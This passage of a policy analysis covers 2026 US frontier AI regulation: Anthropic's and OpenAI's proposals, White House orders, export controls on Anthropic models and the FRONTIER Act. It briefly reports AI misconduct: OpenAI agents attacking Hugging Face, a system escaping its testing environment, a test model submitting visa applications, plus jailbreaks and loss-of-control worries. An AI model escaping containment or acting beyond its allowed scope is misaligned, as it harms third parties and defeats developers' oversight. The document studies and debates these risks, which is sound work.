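Legislators could limit this power by requiring the agency to sue for each remedy. For imminent dangers, the agency could issue temporary orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Legislators could also allow the agency to act only on the four grounds above, not on its own judgement of a model's risk, and require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal. These safeguards would also help the law survive a free-speech challenge.

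The result would be weaker than Amodei's essay suggests. He compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The framework does not clearly require an independent evaluation before each release. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, so a new model could reach customers after only the company had tested it. If legislators also adopted the limit on the agency's judgement, officials could not act against a model they thought dangerous as long as the documents were in order and neither the developer nor a qualified evaluator had found a significant risk. thezvi called the proposal a "prior restraint licensing regime", which describes the essay's comparison with aircraft better than it describes the text of the framework.

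He also complained that Anthropic had ignored models that companies build and use internally. This complaint is overstated, since the risk reports must cover the most dangerous of those models. But the remedies deal with deployment, and none would let the agency stop a training run. This could matter a good deal if the first serious loss of control happened inside a laboratory.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, likewise called for more government authority than current law or any proposal in Congress provided. The European Commission, however, was about to gain similar powers.

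Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called the order "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious" but thought it might strengthen the case for a predictable legal process. But thezvi was less hopeful. Because officials had treated the models as an imminent danger when he saw none, he thought an emergency exception might let them avoid the safeguards. The framework would partly address this by making an emergency order expire unless a judge agreed with it.

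### State laws and preparing for attacks

Under Anthropic's framework, Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, the federal law should replace state law only for particular functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts should resolve any doubt in favour of the states. A developer that complied with the federal law could still be sued under state law.

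These conditions protect the states better than the 2025 moratorium would have, but the minimum standard comes from the framework rather than the states' own rules. A federal law with Anthropic's 15-day reporting deadline could meet the conditions and still replace the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

In the second half of its framework, Anthropic asks governments to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Governments would monitor for new pathogens and stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. They would also pay to secure widely used open-source software and to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now. Many of these measures would be useful even if AI made no further progress, because they also protect against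 natural outbreaks and ordinary hackers.

Anthropic proposes much less on loss of control. It calls this part of its agenda "less mature" and says it is still researching the subject. It mentions only promising directions, such as ways to detect AI systems acting outside their developers' control, and infrastructure to contain them or shut them down. thezvi found this very disappointing. He thought governments should at least start looking for such systems and stop any they found, even before they had a better plan.

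### Amodei's case for waiting until 2026

Amodei argued that AI develops much faster than legislation. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from a toy to what he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". But he thought legislating too early would have been risky. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but it did not know exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless work and missed the most important risks.

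Amodei based this partly on Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. When the company gives itself a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy. He said this dilemma was why he had mixed feelings about SB 1047.

Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better-targeted rules later. Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company introduced in 2026, had supplied much of that evidence. The model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

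Earlier proposals support only part of this account. Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws had "felt like all that was possible". But he had asked senators for compulsory safety tests in 2023, when others were already proposing licences. A year later California's legislature passed SB 1047, so a stronger law was possible in at least one important state.

Amodei's worry about badly aimed rules has better support. In 2023 he warned the Senate mainly about biological weapons, but the first danger he thought undeniable was in cybersecurity. SB 1047's compute threshold of 10^26 operations might also have missed many of Anthropic's 2026 models. But the bill also covered cyberattacks, and a state agency would have updated the threshold every year. A broad law with details that officials can revise is less likely to miss a new danger than the fixed list he described.

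His two main points also conflict. If Congress needs years to pass a law, waiting for conclusive evidence means the law will arrive years after the danger. Amodei partly accepted this, worrying that policymakers' first steps in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology. One solution is to create an agency early and let it settle the technical details later. The framework takes a similar approach and provides for yearly reviews of which developers it covers. Congress could have tried this in 2023. The lack of qualified evaluators was a good reason for caution then, but Anthropic admits that the shortage remains.

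Anthropic's view of enforcement changed more than its view of timing. In 2024 it objected to enforcement before harm occurred. Its framework now includes, as one option for limiting the agency's power, having the agency go through the courts to intervene before a disaster. Mythos Preview gives Anthropic a reason to accept more risk of mistaken enforcement, but it does not make officials better at judging which precautions work. The proposed safeguards suggest that Anthropic still worries about officials' judgment.

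Other critics thought Amodei was still too cautious. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, called the essay "softpedaling" because it mentioned loss of control only in passing. He thought such essays helped keep the public calm about a danger that should alarm it. Amodei had written that AI might soon threaten humanity and require much stricter rules, but that governments should first design policies for the dangers already emerging.

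### How OpenAI's blueprint differs

OpenAI proposes a federal law that builds on the California, New York and Illinois laws and adds a large role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if the developer also meets the money test | The "most capable" models, with no figure given |
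| Main outside test | An independent evaluator regularly reviews the developer's models and risk report | CAISI evaluates a model before its public release |
| If the test finds a serious danger | An agency could seek fines or restrictions | CAISI recommends precautions and the developer decides |
| If the tester has too little time | The agency could treat this as a violation | The developer may release the model without penalty |
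| State frontier laws | Congress may override them narrowly, if the federal law is strong enough | Congress should override them once a federal framework is in place |

OpenAI's testing proposal goes further than Anthropic's in one respect, because the government itself would examine each of the most capable models before public release. This requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. Developers would also pay for a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois, and for periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. These assessments would cover powerful models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI speeding up its own development.

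OpenAI wanted a civilian agency to lead this work, while the White House had just given the job to the National Security Agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought OpenAI's choice was reasonable. He argued that a civilian body working mostly in the open was less likely than a classified process to turn testing into a licence.

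Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". A developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but could then release the model against CAISI's advice. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer would not have to wait.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, criticised the plan clause by clause. She accepted that denying CAISI a veto avoids giving one government office control over what companies may release. But she thought the lack of a veto was the weakest part of the plan for catastrophic risks, since neither publishing a warning nor suing afterwards would undo a disaster. The deadline makes the problem worse, because the developer may proceed automatically if CAISI misses it, so the rule would have the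 least effect when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggested extending a missed deadline for a limited time instead.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was less troubled by the lack of a veto. He expected that if CAISI found something alarming enough, national security officials would step in whether or not the law told them to, and the large companies would take the hint. This may be realistic, but it would leave the most important decisions to officials acting without rules designed for the purpose. Anthropic's experience with export controls later that month shows how such a decision can go.

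Khan also found that OpenAI had left important terms undefined. The duties to test models, protect whistleblowers and pay for severe harms all depend on what counts as a severe risk or harm. She compared this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years after it passed, officials had still not settled what companies must report. Incident reports under OpenAI's blueprint would cover only "deployed models", and it is unclear whether that includes experimental ones like those in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's definition of an incident does not have this limit.

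The disagreement over who should do the testing is partly practical. Both companies want to build up a supply of private evaluators. Khan pointed out that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might set up its own tests sooner and keep them more independent. She also warned that CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement together with the companies it would be measuring. Whoever writes those measures largely decides which models count as dangerous, even if the law is neutral.

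OpenAI's plan for state laws is simpler than Anthropic's. Once a comprehensive federal framework was in place, Congress would override state laws aimed at the same frontier risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because the states test the rules first and Congress then adopts them. States could still legislate on other subjects, such as children's safety and electricity.

Khan objected mainly to the timing. Congress can cancel state laws the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests and certify assessors. Meanwhile, the state laws would be gone and their replacement might not work. OpenAI's condition that the federal framework be "in place" only partly answers this objection, because a framework can be legally in place long before CAISI is ready to test. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could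 test reliably and certify assessors.

thezvi thought the blueprint much better than he had expected and possibly the start of an acceptable deal. He feared, however, that Congress would weaken the safety rules while keeping preemption, and then never return to the subject. He also thought fines of a million dollars, like those in the state laws, were far too small to make the largest companies comply. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on both of California's frontier bills, liked much of the plan but was also very wary of giving up the states' power to act.

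In July OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), defended the approach in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, arguing that California, New York and Illinois were already moving the country towards a common baseline. Their laws are similar, but Illinois could add audits only because Congress had not yet stopped it. Under OpenAI's plan, a state that later wanted to go further on frontier risks would have to persuade Congress first.

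## White House action without a statute, June to December 2026

Congress had passed no frontier safety law by June 2026, when the Trump administration began taking some of the proposed measures on its own authority. Over the next six months it arranged to test models before release, restricted access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, told companies to report incidents, and got six of them to promise to hire outside auditors. It used an executive order, a private letter, requests and a signed pledge, of which only the letter legally bound a company.

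The administration had spent its first year dismantling President Biden's AI safety measures, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It changed course after Anthropic announced in April how good its Mythos model was at hacking. By early May, White House officials were negotiating with the leading AI companies, which cooperated partly to avoid harsher measures.

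### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed signing a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked companies for 90 days of access to their models before release.

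The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asked for up to 30 days of government access to a model before its developer released it to "trusted partners". It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access, and help officials choose the trusted partners, who would receive the model early to strengthen their defences. News reports described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the period ends when trusted partners receive the model, so the public could wait longer.

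Because the test is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas it could work out in advance whether the model crossed a compute threshold. The test also covers only one of the dangers in the proposed laws, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might not qualify. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the policy as being about cybersecurity and national security, not AI safety more broadly.

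The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House also denied on social media that it was conducting AI model oversight, saying such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. On paper, the order required less of developers than Biden's 2023 order, which had made reporting compulsory.

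### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos that the company had released widely that week. Anthropic would need a licence to export or transfer either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, so the restriction also covered foreign users in the country and even Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

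The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways to "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards against misuse. It called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. The department later let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, and it withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. The models were available again the next day.

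Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching people who should not have them. The word "now" implies that the risk had fallen, but Lutnick's explanation included no standard that other developers could apply to their own models.

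The choice of Anthropic invited suspicion because the Defense Department had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, after a dispute over a contract for classified systems, and the two sides were still in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and noted speculation that officials were targeting the company. The request officials made of OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against that speculation, although Anthropic had received an order.

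The February dispute may help explain why Anthropic's framework, published two days before the letter, offered so many ways to limit an agency's discretion. After the letter, the company still thought the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The framework also proposed treating equally capable models equally, which would have mattered here if Anthropic was right that other models had the same weaknesses.

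### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, saying officials had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

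The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. Both periods were shorter than the 30 days in the June order. The uncertainty may have hurt the companies more than the delays did, because neither could tell customers in advance how long the restriction would last. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, blamed a lack of preparation. He said officials had dismissed the risks and had not hired the necessary experts, which led to an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what to approve, PYMNTS reported.

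The framework could have made the process more predictable. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline, and that week the White House arranged to brief companies on it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. The administration then declined to publish the framework, so companies outside the briefing had to decide whether to join the scheme without reading it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers objected.

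There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers and let developers train their models to get a particular score. That reason does not obviously extend to the deadlines, each side's duties or the way to contest a decision. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, listed basic matters that the public still did not know: which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is important to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American developers for early access to models.

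### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence" with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The six companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

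On 4 October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the vice chairs are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

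The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. That gave it until 12 February 2027, or 120 days, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". These cover a wider range of dangers than the June order did, including loss of control. But the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

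Michael's job is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action. California's law, by contrast, sets a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The task force has no statute of its own to enforce, so the effect of its warning depends on the existing powers of its members or other agencies, and on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

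The September accord set no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each of the six companies would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and would aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

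These audits could start a year before Illinois begins requiring audits. But the companies have promised only to hire an auditor by the deadline, and there is no set date for finishing the audit. A company could make its promise to the White House enforceable by including it in the safety framework it publishes under California law.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Such a body could draw on the companies' expertise and update its standards quickly, but it would risk regulatory capture because the companies would write their own rules.

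### Whether this is licensing

The administration's critics called the result a licensing system in all but name. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a longer statement of Conner's argument, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Under a licensing system, the government sets the standards a model must meet and decides who may have it early and when the public may have it.
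2. The administration did all of this for the newest models in June and July.
3. Its treatment of Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request.
4. The system is therefore voluntary in name only.

Conner's organisation is on the left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, on the day of OpenAI's limited release, reached a similar conclusion. Just Security warned, without using the term, that unless there were broader safety rules the department might have no option but to issue further private, one-off orders.

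Anthropic did need a licence for 18 days, but it was an export licence, not a safety licence. For OpenAI, the argument depends on why the company agreed. The letter could not have been punishment for Anthropic staying out of the voluntary framework, because officials had not finished designing the framework. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's products off the market, and it would have been reckless to ignore the possibility that it was next.

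There is less evidence about the months that followed. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials approved later models, only tested them, or did neither. The system also covers fewer developers than a licensing law would. Chinese developers can publish their models' weights without asking the US government, and RANE warned that restricting American companies could let those rivals win.

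### Legal authority and appeals

The June order cites no statute that would let the government make testing compulsory. An essay in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without such a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Keeping testing voluntary therefore protects the government as well as the companies, because officials who only ask a developer to wait have issued no order for a judge to overturn. The developer can refuse, but it then risks a different kind of order. The June order also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government.

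The letter to Anthropic had a firmer legal basis. Just Security identified the likely authority as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends such letters about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. They normally concern particular customers, but this one covered every foreigner. No court appears to have decided whether this power extends to a general-purpose chatbot with unreliable safeguards.

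Anthropic could have applied for a licence or asked the department to reconsider. Suing would have been harder, because the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the law that usually lets companies challenge federal agencies in court. The company could still have argued that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. If releasing a model counts as speech, the government would have had difficulty defending a prior restraint imposed by private letter with no published standard. Anthropic complied, and the government withdrew the letter within three weeks, so the episode set no legal precedent.

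The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president might need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it objected to unchecked discretion. Officials could, for example, secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other. The center wanted Congress to require disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule one.

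### The effect on Congress

The administration's actions could have made a law seem less necessary. If officials can already test models and stop dangerous ones, legislators have less reason to spend time on a difficult bill, and companies can point to the accord as proof that they are acting. Trump's statements against legislation fit this account. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* on 9 October that none of the competing bills would pass that year. But Congress had passed no frontier safety law before June either, so its inaction afterwards is weak evidence that the White House reduced demand for a law.

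Voluntary safety frameworks also led to legislation in California and New York. If six companies have auditors by January 2027, a law requiring audits may become easier to pass, at least in a form that suits those companies.

There are better signs that the episode increased demand for legislation. Several senators wrote to the administration for information about the framework. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law. By October members of both parties had made a wide range of proposals, and by December the Senate had a bill that would have made approval before release a statutory requirement.

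But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after the June export-control letter and before most of these proposals, and midterm elections were approaching. The House "kill switch" bill followed the attack, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke of models that "go rogue" when he endorsed a kill switch in October. Fear of what AI might do explains the bill and his endorsement better than anger at the Commerce Department does. The letter's effect is easier to see in demands for court review and published rules, which would restrain the government as well as the companies. Legislators who distrust the president may also hesitate to let his officials block models, even with those safeguards.

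## The FRONTIER Act, Senate talks and Anthropic's draft bill, July to October 2026

The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill of 2026 on frontier AI, would have let the Commerce Secretary halt a dangerous model but barred the president from doing so by other means. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. Senate talks on a separate bill stalled in September. In October the press published a draft bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to lawmakers. Several of the company's usual allies thought it weaker than the House bill.

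### The Great American AI Act draft

Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan agreed to work with him after Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, to collect comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

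Most of its 45 sections dealt with subjects such as schools and labour statistics. The sections on catastrophic risk would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, $100 million a year and turned it into a regulator. Developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as California requires, and outside organisations licensed by CAISI would have judged whether the developers' precautions were good enough.

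In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), LawAI researcher Charlie Bullock called this the best federal plan for frontier AI so far. He thought the most valuable part was the power to write detailed rules. Under the Illinois law, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so he expected auditors to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set minimum standards and revoke an auditor's licence. It could also require better safety frameworks. xAI, for example, complies with California's law by describing its practices in cursory, general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make it give more detail.

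He also argued that the government should start early because it cannot build expertise in a few months, and it will need people who already know how to regulate AI if AI becomes a serious threat to national security.

In return, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock expected courts to look at what a state law does and not only at how it is worded. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain pig meat as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state law on children's chatbots if companies could obey that law only by changing how they trained their models. He judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block whatever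 states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and their AI commission said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it. Bullock asked the critics which existing bill did meet the moment.

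### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July bill kept the parts about frontier models and dropped most of the rest. Its original sponsors were three Republicans and three Democrats. The House text sorts developers into three groups, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it in this table.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
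| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; register; send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months |

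A developer must pass both the spending test and the sales test to move into a group with heavier duties. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold nothing would therefore have only the lightest duties, although its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The state laws, by contrast, mostly let developers decide what to promise in their frameworks. But the under secretary could raise the compute threshold and not lower it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, so the bill might not cover them, and only Congress could fix that.

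The licensed evaluators would examine whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. One way to read the test is:

probability of benefit × size of benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe

A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion. It would pass the test if it were certain to bring $50 billion in benefits, but fail if it were certain to bring only $5 billion. The test sets no upper limit on risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. It also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well for the worst outcomes, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to basing policy on extinction forecasts. Evaluators would propose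 their own methods when they applied for a licence, and the department would have to decide whether they were adequate.

The bill gives evaluators a good reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Evaluators would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing the licence would have to be their main incentive.

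A developer would have two weeks to tell the evaluator how it planned to fix any problems, and the evaluator would then give an opinion on the plan. The developer could face fines of $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the recommended changes, and Bullock had made the same complaint about the June draft. His other complaint was that the draft protected only whistleblowers who reported lawbreaking, and the July text has no whistleblower section.

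### Emergency orders

Bullock's list of the June draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk contains no power to stop a model. The July bill devotes a long section to such a power. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models in between, which probably helps explain the addition. An order would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary decision that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and issues a provisional order to stop or restrict it. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
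2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding.

Unless the developer has a constitutional claim, a court cannot review the order until it is final. Even then, the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The restrictions on Anthropic in June lasted 18 days, so a similar order could end before a judge could consider it. A developer that disobeyed could be fined $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

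The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could be years away. This would help officials deal with a model that might slowly escape control, and it would give them more discretion than the word "imminent" suggests.

The section would also bar any official, "including the President", from restricting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue immediately if one tried. The limit would apply only to restrictions imposed for that reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cited "diversion risks" in June, so a future administration might cite concerns about foreign access and use export controls again.

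### Preemption without an end date

The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but for longer. States could no longer impose their own disclosure, outside audit or incident reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. That would displace the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue over violations, though their cases would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same conduct.

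General laws and laws protecting children would survive. A state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, might also survive because it would not require disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The bill would block state licensing, since it forbids states from requiring developers to obtain certification or approval.

The three-year limit disappeared between June and July. The introduced text of the House bill has no expiry date, although news coverage in September still reported a three-year limit. A limit would have put pressure on Congress to reconsider, because states could have started legislating again when it ran out. Without one, a weak federal rule could stay in force simply because Congress never revisited it.

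### The effect of the summer's incidents

News that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face arrived as the sponsors were preparing to introduce the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said in the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have covered the incident better than California's law does, since developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

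The incidents gave sponsors a vivid example and encouraged others to write their own bills. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model to have a kill switch controlled by its company. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that he planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects.

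These proposals differed on who should stop a dangerous model, so although legislators agreed that the incidents were alarming, no single proposal won a majority. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that by mid-September several bills had sponsors from both parties, but none had enough support to advance. The FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee and the other committees to which the House had referred it on the day it was introduced.

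### Why no bill moved before the election

President Trump opposed new restrictions. In September he wrote on social media that fears about AI were a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The June action against Anthropic showed that the government had some power, though no court had ruled on whether officials could use export law this way.

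A bill normally needs the Speaker's support to reach the House floor, and Speaker Mike Johnson thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were exaggerated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, and he added that they could slow down if they wanted to. He also said a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

Johnson's point about China is a reasonable objection to a pause that binds only American companies, but a much weaker one to the FRONTIER Act, which would let companies keep developing models while evaluators checked their precautions. He also overlooks competition when he argues for self-regulation. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why some AI executives had said they would slow down only if others did too.

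Some Republicans disagreed with the president about the danger but did not want strict rules. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax", but wanted the industry to design its own rules first, some of which Congress could later put into law.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. It built on a bill by Thune and Klobuchar that had cleared committee in the previous Congress. They had not released the new text, so outsiders could not tell how strict it was. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She wanted strong federal standards with independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws for anything weaker.

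By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two parties had not agreed on a text. He also said the committee could consider a bill only in the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January. Kennedy had already predicted that an AI bill would be impossible before the election and unlikely after it.

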